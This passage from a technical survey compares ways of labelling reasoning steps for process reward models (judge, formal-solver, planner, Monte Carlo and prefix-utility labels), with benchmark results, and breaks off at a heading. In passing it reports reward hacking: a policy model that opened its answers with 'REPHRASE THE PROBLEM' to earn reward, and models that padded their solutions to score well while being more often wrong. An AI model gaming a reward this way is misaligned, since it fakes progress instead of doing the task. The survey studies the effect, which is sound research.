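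On the Olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct failed to locate the first error in 63.4% of flawed solutions. It either accepted the solution or put the error at the wrong step, and both mistakes give at least one step a wrong label. If a judge accepts every step of a solution whose final answer is wrong, it must have missed an error, as in the 18 such solutions that Xie, Zhao and colleagues found. When a flawed solution reaches the right answer, checking that answer doesn't reveal the judge's mistake.

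Kamoi and colleagues object that judge labels merely distil a stronger model's abilities into the reward model. This objection matters most when the aim is to check the strongest models, because no stronger judge exists for them.

### Labels from solvers and proof checkers

Kamoi and colleagues used formal tools to label 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, labelled 20,000 steps in logic problems. Suppose the premises are "P implies Q", "Q implies R" and P, and the task is to derive R. A solution first derives Q from "P implies Q" and P. To check this step, Z3 takes the premises it cites together with the negation of its conclusion:

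$$(\neg P \lor Q) \land P \land \neg Q.$$

No assignment of true and false to P and Q satisfies this formula, so the step is valid. Suppose the solution then derives R from Q and "P implies Q". The formula is now

$$Q \land (\neg P \lor Q) \land \neg R,$$

which is true if Q is true and R is false. The step is invalid because it cites the wrong premise, even though R does follow from the premises as a whole.

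In one of the published training examples, as in step C, the model reached a true conclusion by a bad inference. The task was to determine whether a certain predicate was false, and one of the supplied facts established that it was. The model instead cited a fact about a different predicate with a similar name, so Z3 marked the step incorrect. The solver caught the error because the required format makes the model name its premises.

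The other 20,000 steps came from grade-school word problems. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, translated each problem into a formal theorem and wrote a proof, which the proof checker Isabelle then checked. Isabelle normally halts at the first error. To get a label for every step, the researchers ran Isabelle once per step, each time inserting the keyword "sorry", which makes it accept a claim without proof, into every other step. Each label therefore assumes that the other steps are right, as in the "each step on its own" column above. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) had earlier derived labels from the error messages of another proof checker, Lean 4, but followed the first-error convention.

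Kamoi and colleagues count one language-model call per solution for these labels, compared with eight calls per step for typical Monte Carlo labels. Training on the formal labels also helps models judge steps written in ordinary text. On ProcessBench, it raised the chance that a model scores a random valid step above a random invalid one from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model. Best-of-7 accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose much less, from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama model and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen model.

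A formal label establishes only whether a formal step follows from formal premises. *VeriBound* (2026), a theoretical analysis, therefore uses different symbols for the tool's labels and for the true labels on the tasks where people will use the reward model. In one of Kamoi and colleagues' examples, the translated problem calculates a man's age in 2010 by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to his current age. Isabelle accepted the step that substitutes his current age into this formula. The label is correct for the formal text, even though that text makes no sense as a problem about ages.

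The trained model can also become too strict. One solution harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step. The Llama model scored that step 1.00 before the formal training and 0.68 after it.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues face the translation problem more directly, because they check ordinary solutions instead of formal ones. For each step, a language model writes a Lean 4 statement that should hold if the step is correct, and a second model tries to prove it. There are four possible outcomes:

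- The step needs no check, for example because it only repeats something.
- The translation fails. Lean 4 handles algebra and number theory well, but geometry and combinatorics are harder to express.
- The translation succeeds and the prover finds a proof.
- The translation succeeds but the prover finds no proof.

The last outcome does not show that the step is wrong, because the translator may have written a false statement for a correct step, or the prover may have run out of attempts. A modest number of attempts proved more than 80% of the statements, but many steps remain in doubt. Liu, Yuan and colleagues therefore don't treat a missing proof as an error. They train a small network to turn the sequence of outcomes into one score for the whole solution.

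A successful proof can mislead too. The obvious translation of step C is the equation 16/64 = 1/4, which any prover can prove. The translation has kept the conclusion and lost the crossing-out of digits that makes the step invalid. To catch the error, the translator would have to write down the rule behind it: for all digits $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$\frac{10a + b}{10b + c} = \frac{a}{c}.$$

This holds for 16/64 but fails for 12/24, so no prover could prove it. With the equation alone, a proof checker accepts A, B and C and rejects only D.

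*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids a learned scorer altogether and uses programmatic checks directly as a training reward.

### Labels from planners

In formal planning problems, a program can also measure progress. Pisano and Navigli generated 14,714 problems in a standard planning language, from 11 families of tasks such as stacking blocks and pushing boxes through a maze. At each point in a problem, their program picks several random actions, labels them, and writes each one as an English sentence. It then uses a planner to find the best action and takes it to reach the next point. This process produced 984,974 labelled steps on ordinary processors, without a language model. Because the program advances only by optimal actions, no labelled step comes after an error.

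| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules of the task | 0 |
| Is legal but makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Is legal but has to be undone later | 0.5 |
| Is legal but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Belongs to a shortest plan | 1 |

Only the boundary between 0 and 0.25 separates invalid steps from valid ones. The other levels measure usefulness, based on what an ideal planner could do rather than what a policy model could do. Pushing a box into a corner may be legal and still make the puzzle unsolvable. At a threshold of 0.5, a reward model that has learned these labels would classify that move as an error.

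Adding the planning data to existing training sets improved first-error detection on ProcessBench by widely varying amounts. Average F1 rose from 30.4% to 44.0% for a model trained on Math-Shepherd, a dataset with Monte Carlo labels, and from 60.6% to 62.9% for one trained on PRM800K. Further training on planning data raised the score of the strongest model, by Zhang and colleagues, only from 73.5% to 73.6%. On MR-Ben, a benchmark that also covers subjects such as medicine and physics, the same three models gained 14.3, 5.9 and 3.1 percentage points. The models with planning data were also trained on more data in total, so some of the gain may come from quantity.

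Translation is also a weakness here, in the opposite direction. The English sentences are accurate, but they follow templates and read nothing like a model's own reasoning, so Pisano and Navigli recommend mixing them with natural solutions.

### Learning the first error from solution-level labels

Jia and colleagues' weakest-link method needs no step labels. It relies on the principle that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. The training data only label each whole solution as right or wrong, usually based on its final answer, and the reward model must learn to locate the error.

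The model outputs a probability $p_t$ that the prefix up to step $t$ contains an error. A pooling formula combines these into one probability for the solution, and training compares that probability with the verdict. Using the maximum, as the principle suggests, failed because the model could fit the verdicts by judging only the last prefix, which is the complete solution. It became an outcome reward model, with error probabilities that stayed near zero until the final step.

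The researchers replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favours high probabilities:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_t p_t \exp(p_t/\alpha)}{\sum_t \exp(p_t/\alpha)}.$$

Lowering the temperature $\alpha$ gives more weight to the highest probability. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.40 and the maximum is 0.90. The formula gives 0.54 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.87 at $\alpha = 0.2$. Every prefix keeps some weight, so the early ones still affect the model.

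Training locates the error by comparing solutions. It raises the error probabilities of a wrong solution's prefixes, especially those that are already high, and lowers all of them for a right solution. A prefix that ends in "3 × 8 = 24" occurs in both right and wrong solutions, so training pushes its error probability both up and down. A prefix that ends in "3 × 8 = 26" occurs almost only in wrong solutions, so its error probability rises.

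Jia and colleagues prove that, at a low enough temperature, the true prefix labels are the unique best solution of this training problem. The proof assumes a fixed limit on how many times more often error-free prefixes occur in wrong solutions than in right ones. This assumption fails for a problem that the policy model never solves, because all its prefixes, including the error-free ones, occur only in wrong solutions. The labels for that problem then give no way to tell a valid opening from an error. The method therefore still depends partly on a policy model, a dependence that validity labels are supposed to avoid.

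The method also needs each verdict to match the reasoning. The researchers guaranteed this in one experiment by deriving the verdicts from PRM800K's human step labels. The resulting model had an average F1 of 64.3% on ProcessBench, close to that of a model trained on the step labels themselves. Another experiment took verdicts from final answers and used a different base model and the Math-Shepherd solutions. F1 was then 40.2%, compared with 27.8% for Monte Carlo labels on the same solutions and 38.1% for the best competing method. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap between 64.3% and 40.2% comes from wrong verdicts.

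A separate test addressed that question. The researchers replaced some of the correct PRM800K solutions with flawed ones and kept the verdict "correct".

| Correct solutions replaced | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64.3% |
| 5% | 62.4% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 15% | 62.8% |
| 20% | 62.0% |

The loss is small, but the test is milder than the real problem. Replacing 20% roughly matches the share of right-answer solutions to MATH problems that the ProcessBench experts found to be flawed, but for Omni-MATH that share was over half. The replacements also only had to contain an error, not reach the right answer. An error that usually leads to a wrong answer still appears in many solutions with the verdict "wrong", which can outweigh a few false verdicts. Step C, by contrast, led to 1/4 in all eight tries, so judging by final answers would give all of those solutions the verdict "correct",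 and training would lower step C's error probability.

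## Labelling steps for usefulness

Researchers who label steps for usefulness accept a good label for step C, which cancels the sixes in 16/64. They judge a step by how much it helps a model reach the right answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, on the grounds that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded outcome.

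Others argue that step scores should measure usefulness rather than validity. According to *Rewarding Progress*, step scores should raise final accuracy, and a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds a solution. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, call correctness a useful but indirect proxy, because a valid step can leave the rest of the solution fragile and an incomplete or unusual opening can contain the key idea.

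The argument is most convincing for search, where a scorer compares unfinished solutions. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Starting from 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step "4 − 3 = 1" is correct, but the remaining numbers 1, 1 and 2 can't make 24. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled steps once for logical correctness alone and once for being both correct and helpful. The two sets of labels agreed on 56.9% of steps in the Game of 24 and on 98.6% in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. So in grade-school problems, valid steps seldom lead to a dead end, and the choice of criterion matters much less.

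Usefulness labels are also cheap in human effort. They need one known answer per problem and nobody to read the steps.

### Monte Carlo labels

Wang and colleagues' procedure, from 2023, became the standard way to produce such labels. They first sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two language models and removed duplicates, which left about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. For each step, another model, the completer, then finished the solution eight times from that point. A program compared the eight final answers $a_1, \ldots, a_8$ with the correct answer $a^*$. With $N$ completions, the two possible labels are

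$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}.$$

The four candidate first steps for simplifying 16/64 led to 8, 6, 8 and 2 correct answers out of 8. Their soft labels are 1, 0.75, 1 and 0.25, but all four have a hard label of 1, including the incorrect step "16/64 = 1/3".

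Hard labels become more lenient as the number of completions grows. A step with a value of 0.25 gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1 - 0.75^N$, which is 68% for 4 completions, 90% for 8 and 99% for 16. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they checked the labels of 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time with 4 completions and less often with more, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. They still trained on hard labels because a language model can predict them as two ordinary tokens, and they found little difference between reward models trained on the two kinds of label. The 86% was measured on GSM8K problems, where validity and usefulness nearly coincide, so it is weak evidence of how accurate hard labels are on Olympiad problems.

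A soft label has its own weakness, sampling error. If the true value is $V$, the standard error of the fraction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{N}},$$

or 0.15 for $V = 0.75$ and $N = 8$. Six successes in eight tries are compatible with any value from about 0.35 to 0.97, at 95% confidence. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 75 completions. Measuring the change from one step to the next is harder still, because both estimates are noisy. If a step does nothing and the value stays at 0.75, two sets of eight completions will still differ by 0.25 or more about 38% of the time.

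Generating eight completions per step already takes a lot of compute. A ten-step solution needs 80 completions. If all steps are equally long and every completion ends at step 10, a completion from step 1 adds nine new steps, one from step 2 adds eight, and so on. Labelling the ten steps therefore takes 8 × 45 = 360 steps of new text. For all of Math-Shepherd, Zhou and colleagues estimate 35.6 million completions by a model with 7 billion parameters.

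In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated 16 completions per step for solutions to 40,000 problems. This took about 14 days on eight A100 processors with their larger model. They had already reduced the number of completions needed by teaching the policy model to mark off its own steps, which cut the average from 9.9 steps per solution to 6.8. With a fixed computing budget, one must also choose between more solutions and more completions per step. In the experiments in *Rewarding Progress*, more solutions worked better when the budget was small, and more completions worked better when it was large.

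In 2023 the labels were good enough to be useful. Wang and colleagues' reward model picked a correct solution for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, choosing from 256 solutions per problem written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. An outcome reward model scored 40.4% and a majority vote 39.4%. Their labels also outperformed PRM800K's human labels on MATH, but their dataset was four times as large, and its solutions resembled the test solutions more closely than PRM800K's GPT-4 solutions did. Later work found these labels weak at locating errors.

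### Copying the outcome onto every step

Yu and colleagues label steps without the extra completions. They sample solutions, check each final answer, and label every step in a solution 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. These labels are sound as estimates of value, though they look crude as validity labels, since a good opening step gets a 0 whenever the solution fails later.

Suppose 40 sampled solutions begin with the same first step and 30 of them end correctly. The reward model sees the same prefix 40 times, with label 1 in 30 cases and 0 in the other 10, and it must give one score $v$ to all of them. The squared error is

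$$30(v-1)^2 + 10v^2,$$

which is smallest at $v = 0.75$, the fraction that succeeded. In general, for solutions $i$ with outcome labels $y_i$, the best score for a prefix is the average label of the solutions that share it:

$$v(x, s_{1:t}) = \frac{\sum_{i\,:\,i \text{ begins with } s_{1:t}} y_i}{\text{number of solutions that begin with } s_{1:t}}.$$

With enough samples, this average approaches the value under the model that wrote the solutions.

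However, long prefixes rarely occur twice. When a prefix occurs only once, its copied label is a Monte Carlo label based on a single completion, the one already in the solution. If the true value is 0.75, the label's standard error is 0.43. The reward model has to average over similar but not identical prefixes, so it needs many solutions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that outcome labels may require a considerably larger dataset than step labels. But labelling one ten-step solution by Monte Carlo takes 360 steps of text, enough to generate 36 new ten-step solutions.

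Jia and colleagues' weakest-link method uses the same right-or-wrong verdicts to train for validity instead. Its loss requires only that at least one prefix of a wrong solution get a low score, whereas copying the verdict to every prefix trains each prefix's score to predict the outcome. The two methods can use identical training data, so the loss determines whether the scores reflect validity or usefulness.

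In the Game of 24, Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 11% of the time on its own. Beam search guided by a reward model trained on copied labels raised this to 78.7% with 20 candidates and 98.3% with 100. Yu and colleagues also trained reward models on the two sets of step labels described above. The reward model trained on logical correctness alone failed to guide the search. The one trained on labels that required a step to be both correct and helpful became effective earliest in training, and the one trained on copied labels caught up after more training. On GSM8K with 20 candidates, the share of final candidates with the right answer was 65.8% for copied labels, 65.9% for correctness and 67.4% for correctness and helpfulness together. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a later system, PRIME, that also derives step rewards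 from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the policy model's new solutions.

### Value, advantage and gain

A value label mixes the contribution of a step with the difficulty of the problem and the quality of everything before it. Xiong and colleagues point out that the usual hard label treats a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% just like one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. Two alternatives subtract a baseline, and they differ in which one:

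$$\begin{aligned}
\text{value:} \quad & V^{\pi}(x, s_{1:t}) \\
\text{advantage:} \quad & A^{\mu}(x, s_{1:t}) = V^{\mu}(x, s_{1:t}) - V^{\mu}(x, s_{1:t-1}) \\
\text{gain:} \quad & G^{m}(x, s_{1:t}) = V^{m}(x, s_{1:t}) - V^{m}(x, \varnothing)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy model. The advantage is a step's progress, as in *Rewarding Progress*, measured with a separate model $\mu$ called the prover. The gain, from Zhou and colleagues, uses a small student model $m$ to compare the prefix with no prefix ($\varnothing$).

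For steps A to D, let the prover be a best-of-4 version of the policy model, which tries four times and succeeds if any try does. Its value follows from the policy model's own, with no further sampling:

$$V^{\mu} = 1 - (1 - V^{\pi})^4.$$

Suppose also that a weaker student simplifies 16/64 in 2 of 8 tries without help. After steps A, B, C and D, it succeeds in 8, 2, 8 and 0 of 8 tries, respectively. As before, the table treats these invented counts as exact.

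| First step | Value, policy model | Advantage, best-of-4 prover | Gain, policy model | Gain, weaker student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Divide both numbers by 16 | 1.00 | +0.004 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| B. "Both numbers are even" | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C. Cancel the sixes | 1.00 | +0.004 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| D. "16/64 = 1/3" | 0.25 | −0.31 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

No column distinguishes step A from step C, and only the three columns that subtract a baseline show that step B adds nothing. The columns also differ in how much they credit step A. The best-of-4 prover would solve this problem 99.6% of the time without step A, so the step can hardly help that prover, but it greatly improves the weaker student's chances.

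Because A to D are first steps, their advantage and gain are equal when the same model measures both. The two differ at the second step. The next table uses the policy model for all three quantities.

| Prefix | Value | Advantage of the last step | Gain of the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then "The simplified fraction is 1/4." | 1.00 | 0 | +0.25 |
| B, then "64 is larger than 16." | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
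| D, then "But 3 × 16 = 48, so 1/3 is wrong." | 0.75 | +0.50 | 0 |

Only the advantage credits the repair in the last row. Value alone credits the step in the second row because the problem is easy. Gain credits the step in the first row for help that came from an earlier step. For a single model, the gain of a prefix is the sum of the advantages of its steps, so an error followed by its correction (−0.50, then +0.50) gives a gain of zero.

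Beam search may keep different candidates depending on whether it ranks them by value, meaning the prefix's chance of success, or by how much the latest step changed that chance. *Rewarding Progress* gives an example in which one candidate step lowers its prefix's chance of success by 0.05 and another raises its prefix's chance by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the first and discards the second, because the first prefix had a higher chance to begin with.

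### Choosing the model that completes the solution

The completing model affects every label described so far. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave labels closer to human ones. Completers trained on the questions being labelled also did better. This is a little surprising, since a model that has memorized an answer could reach it from any prefix. These completers evidently still followed the steps they were given.

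A stronger completer, or prover, is not always better for measuring progress. If the prover succeeds from every prefix or fails from every prefix, each step has an advantage of about zero. Using the policy model as its own prover doesn't help in reinforcement learning either. Rewarding final answers already pushes the policy model, on average, toward each step in proportion to that step's advantage under the policy model, so adding that advantage to the reward provides no new information.

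The theoretical part of *Rewarding Progress* identifies two properties of a good prover. Its advantages should vary substantially across the steps the policy model might take, so that they distinguish those steps, and they should not point in the opposite direction from the policy model's own advantages. A prover can have both properties even if it is weaker than the policy model. A best-of-4 prover suits a policy model with a low success rate, because a step that raises the policy model's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the prover's from 0.19 to 0.48, a gain nearly three times as large.

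The researchers tried this with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. They ranked candidates by a combined score,

$$V^{\pi}(x, s_{1:t}) + \alpha A^{\mu}(x, s_{1:t}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. They used 0.5 for the two smaller models and 0.2 for the largest. Beam search with a best-of-4 prover was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model, and needed between a fifth and two thirds of the computation for the same accuracy. For the 2B policy model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 27B policy model did better with the 9B model as prover than with itself.

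In reinforcement learning, the combined reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over an outcome reward model for both the 2B and 9B policy models, and training needed five to six times fewer samples. The 2B model was the best prover for both, even though each policy model overtook it early in training.

An attempt to reward the prover's value instead of its advantage failed because the policy model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover solves most problems with or without rephrasing, so this empty step had a high value and was rewarded, although its advantage would have been close to zero. In two of the four published examples, the model then gave a wrong answer. It calculated the number of ways to choose 4 people out of 25 as 104,005, when the correct number is 12,650.

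Value can still work as a reward if it doesn't accumulate across steps. *ProcessThinker* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about videos that rewards a solution with the average value of its prefixes. Adding steps therefore doesn't raise the reward by itself, except through a separate, capped bonus. The system's accuracy averaged 59.7% over four benchmarks, and 57.9% when the researchers added a reward for the final answer.

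### Estimating usefulness without completions

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including an answer it hasn't written. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use this to measure how much a step changes the model's expectations about the answer. They take the correct answer $a^*$ and $M$ plausible wrong answers $\tilde a_1, \ldots, \tilde a_M$, most of them sampled from the model, and compute

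$$r(s) = \log\frac{p(a^* \mid x, s)}{p(a^* \mid x)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\frac{p(\tilde a_m \mid x, s)}{p(\tilde a_m \mid x)}.$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information between the step and the correct answer, which is positive if the step makes that answer more probable. The second term subtracts the same quantity for the wrong answers.

Suppose that 1/3 is the only wrong answer, and that the model initially gives 1/4 a probability of 0.6 and 1/3 a probability of 0.1. If step A changes these to 0.9 and 0.02, its score is log(0.9/0.6) − log(0.02/0.1), or 2.0. If step D changes them to 0.15 and 0.8, its score is −3.5. Step B changes neither probability and scores 0. Step C writes "1/4", as step A does, so this method will probably give it a high score too.

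The wrong answers are essential because a step can make every short numerical answer more probable, right or wrong, just by bringing the solution closer to its end. The subtraction removes this effect. When Lee and colleagues used only the first term, the trained reward model scored a random right step above a random wrong one 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. With both terms, it did so 76.5% of the time.

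They compared the method with Monte Carlo labelling on the same 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions, using the same 8-billion-parameter model to compute both sets of labels. The method took 16% of the time and 2% of the generated tokens that Monte Carlo labelling needed. The third row of the table combines value with an advantage, as in *Rewarding Progress*.

| Labels | Labelling time | Tokens generated | Average F1, ProcessBench |
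|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 8 completions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 27.7% |
| Mutual information | 0.16 | 0.02 | 34.6% |
| Value plus advantage | 1.17 | 2.38 | 36.6% |
| Monte Carlo for the first step, then mutual information | 0.30 | 0.18 | 36.8% |

The last row is there because scores for opening steps were noisy, presumably since the model is still unsure of the answer that early. In best-of-N selection, the mutual-information labels also beat the Monte Carlo labels on two benchmarks whose problems differ from the training problems, scoring 76.3% against 73.5% on one and 15.2% against 13.6% on the other. These results cover only one size of reward model, and the researchers did not test the labels in reinforcement learning.

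Their theoretical justification is weaker than their results. They derive the score as an approximation to the Jeffreys divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. But a divergence can't be negative, and the score for step D is −3.5. They treat the correct answer as a sample from the model's beliefs after the step, which is reasonable when the step leads the model to the right answer but not when it misleads the model.

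Avoiding completions matters most when a step can't be repeated. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) deals with agents, language models that act in the world, for example by sending emails or deleting files. An agent can't send an email, see the result, and then go back to try again. The proposed measure needs two versions of a model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, which most developers who use reinforcement learning already have. An action's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the later version to its probability under the earlier one. The researchers prove that this score recovers the advantage function of the optimal policy.

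### The Prefix Utility Model

Zhou and colleagues put more work into the completions instead. They trained their Prefix Utility Model (PUM) on 20,000 solutions that seven open models from five organizations wrote for MATH training problems. They cut each solution at several points between 10% and 90% of its length, ignoring step boundaries. Six small student models, averaging about 2 billion parameters, then each completed every prefix eight times, for 48 completions per prefix.

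The students did not always agree. For most of them, prefixes of correct solutions became more helpful on average as they got longer, while prefixes of wrong solutions were roughly neutral at first and then harmful. On individual prefixes they agreed only moderately, and agreement was higher between students with similar success rates. A weak student may benefit from a hint about strategy that a strong one doesn't need. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat usefulness as having a part that all students share and a part that depends on the student. To estimate the shared part, they rescale each student's gains to a common mean and spread, and average them:

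$$G(x, p) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{m=1}^{6} \frac{V^m(x,p) - V^m(x,\varnothing) - \mu_m}{\sigma_m},$$

where $p$ is the prefix, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of student $m$'s gains.

PUM doesn't learn to predict this number. It learns from 280,000 pairs of prefixes which of the two has the higher average gain. Some pairs come from two points in the same solution. Others come from different solutions to the same problem and differ in length by at most 5%, so PUM can't rely on length to choose between them. If $U(x,p)$ is PUM's score and $\Delta = U(x,p_1) - U(x,p_2)$, the loss is

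$$-t\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-t)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta)),$$

with $t = 1$ if the first prefix is better, 0 if the second is, and 0.5 for a tie. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function again. If the first prefix is better and PUM scores it 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If PUM scores it 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

Both prefixes in a pair belong to the same problem, so when one average is subtracted from the other, the success rate without a prefix, $V^m(x,\varnothing)$, cancels out, and so does $\mu_m$. This leaves the difference between the two prefixes' values, divided by $\sigma_m$. The baseline affects the labels only through that scale factor, so the subtraction that defines gain has very little effect on them. PUM therefore learns to rank prefixes by their average value for six students.

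The researchers compared PUM with three other reward models, all built on the same 4-billion-parameter language model:

- a standard process reward model, trained on Math-Shepherd labels
- a conditional reward model (CRM), which links partial solutions to final outcomes and was also trained on Math-Shepherd labels
- a process Q-value model (PQM), which predicts value and was trained on the same collection of prefixes as PUM

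The table gives the accuracy of two policy models, using beam search with 100 candidates, on 500 problems from MATH and on the GAOKAO 2023 set.

| Policy model, test set | Standard | PQM | CRM | PUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 69.2 | 66.0 | 74.6 | **78.0** |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GAOKAO | 42.3 | 65.5 | 66.9 | **71.4** |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 23.0 | 53.0 | 65.6 | **73.6** |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GAOKAO | 27.0 | 43.9 | 53.3 | **63.9** |

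PUM also performed best with 4, 8 and 20 candidates. A larger search made the standard model worse in some cases. On MATH with the Llama policy model, its accuracy fell from 43.2% with 4 candidates to 23.0% with 100, because a wider search is more likely to find a bad prefix that the reward model scores too highly.

None of the models that Zhou and colleagues compare was trained on validity labels. Their "correctness" models were trained on Math-Shepherd, whose labels record whether a completion reached the right answer, so the results don't establish their claim that usefulness beats correctness. The standard model and CRM were also trained on different solutions than PUM was. Only the comparison with PQM holds the prefixes constant, and there subtracting a baseline can't explain PUM's lead, for the reason just given. Averaging over six students is a likelier explanation.

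Changing how much weight each student receives provides some support for this. A version of PUM that gave most weight to weak students worked better for the Llama policy model, and one that gave most weight to strong students worked better for a 32-billion-parameter policy model. The labelling took 6.72 million completions by small models, and the researchers estimate that Math-Shepherd required 18.5 times as much computation.

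For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several solutions to a problem and rewards each one relative to the others. They first combined step rewards with the usual reward for a correct final answer, then used step rewards alone. The table gives the weighted average accuracy on the test problems.

| Step reward | With final-answer reward | Alone |
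|---|---|---|
| None | 55.21% | – |
| Standard | 53.55% | 47.89% |
| PQM | 49.22% | 48.78% |
| PUM | **58.09%** | **57.21%** |

PUM was the only step reward that improved accuracy over rewarding final answers alone, although not on every test. On Minerva Math, for example, accuracy fell from 29.0% to 28.7%. When the standard model or PQM was the only reward, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed because the policy model had learned to write longer solutions that scored well but were more often wrong.

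Part of the standard model's failure may come from how the researchers turned its scores into rewards. They subtracted 0.5 from each score, so every additional step that scores above 0.5 adds to the total reward, even if it is padding. For PUM they used the change in score from one segment to the next, which is close to zero for a segment that adds nothing. But PQM's rewards were also changes in score, and it still collapsed, so the form of the reward can't be the whole explanation.

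A high PUM score does not guarantee that every step is sound. In one published example from beam search, the solution with the highest PUM score had the correct slope for a tangent line but then an algebraic error in the last simplification, which gave 3*e*/4 instead of *e*/4.

Step rewards helped most on problems that the policy model could not yet solve. When every solution in a group is wrong, all of them get the same final-answer reward, so the policy model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. Zhou and colleagues collected 5,700 problems on which the model had failed in all 16 attempts. After 20 training steps on these problems, accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher with PUM's rewards alone than with final-answer rewards. Training with final-answer rewards took about 5.4 times as many further steps to approach the same level.

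## What models trained on each kind of label can do

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared the three main kinds of label. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, one on Monte Carlo labels, one on a judge's labels, one on the human labels in PRM800K and one on Math-Shepherd's published Monte Carlo labels.

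All four models were tested in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, and the reward model picked the solution whose step scores had the highest product. In the other test, the reward model had to find the first error in solutions from ProcessBench.

| Training labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
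| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5% |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9% |

The first three models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The Math-Shepherd model comes last on both, so models trained on Monte Carlo labels aren't always better at picking answers.

Only the comparison between the team's own Monte Carlo labels and the judge labels is fully controlled, because those two models were trained on the same 860,000 solutions. Switching from Monte Carlo to judge labels lowered best-of-8 accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and raised F1 by 6.4 points. The human-labelled solutions came from a different policy model and covered only MATH problems, so the last column may partly reflect the solutions rather than the labels.

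The best-of-8 differences are very small. A majority vote, which needs no reward model, scored 66.2%, better than all four reward models. The highest possible score was 74.7%, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions was right. Most of the one-point gap between the models trained on Monte Carlo and human labels comes from one test set, Minerva Math, where they scored 41.9% and 37.1%, a difference of 13 problems out of 272. Over the other six sets, the average gap is under 0.4 points. In an earlier trial by the same team, a model trained on soft Monte Carlo labels scored 64.4%, below the human-label model.

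The differences on ProcessBench are much larger, and they grow with problem difficulty. On GSM8K, the team's Monte Carlo model had the highest F1 of the four, at 74.0%, compared with 68.2% for the model trained on human labels and 60.9% for the one trained on judge labels. This is unsurprising because validity and usefulness nearly coincide on grade-school problems. The table gives the results on OlympiadBench.

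| Training labels | First errors located | Flawless solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 12.7% | 41.3% | 19.4% |
| Judge | 24.7% | 97.1% | 39.4% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 35.7% | 87.3% | 50.7% |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 7.4% | 93.8% | 13.7% |

The team's Monte Carlo model rejected more than half of the solutions that had no errors. A model that has learned to predict success could easily make this mistake, because a sound step in an Olympiad problem often leaves a poor chance of reaching the answer. But the Math-Shepherd model, trained on the same kind of label, accepted nearly everything, so the label type can't fully explain the rejections.

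### Why the order reverses

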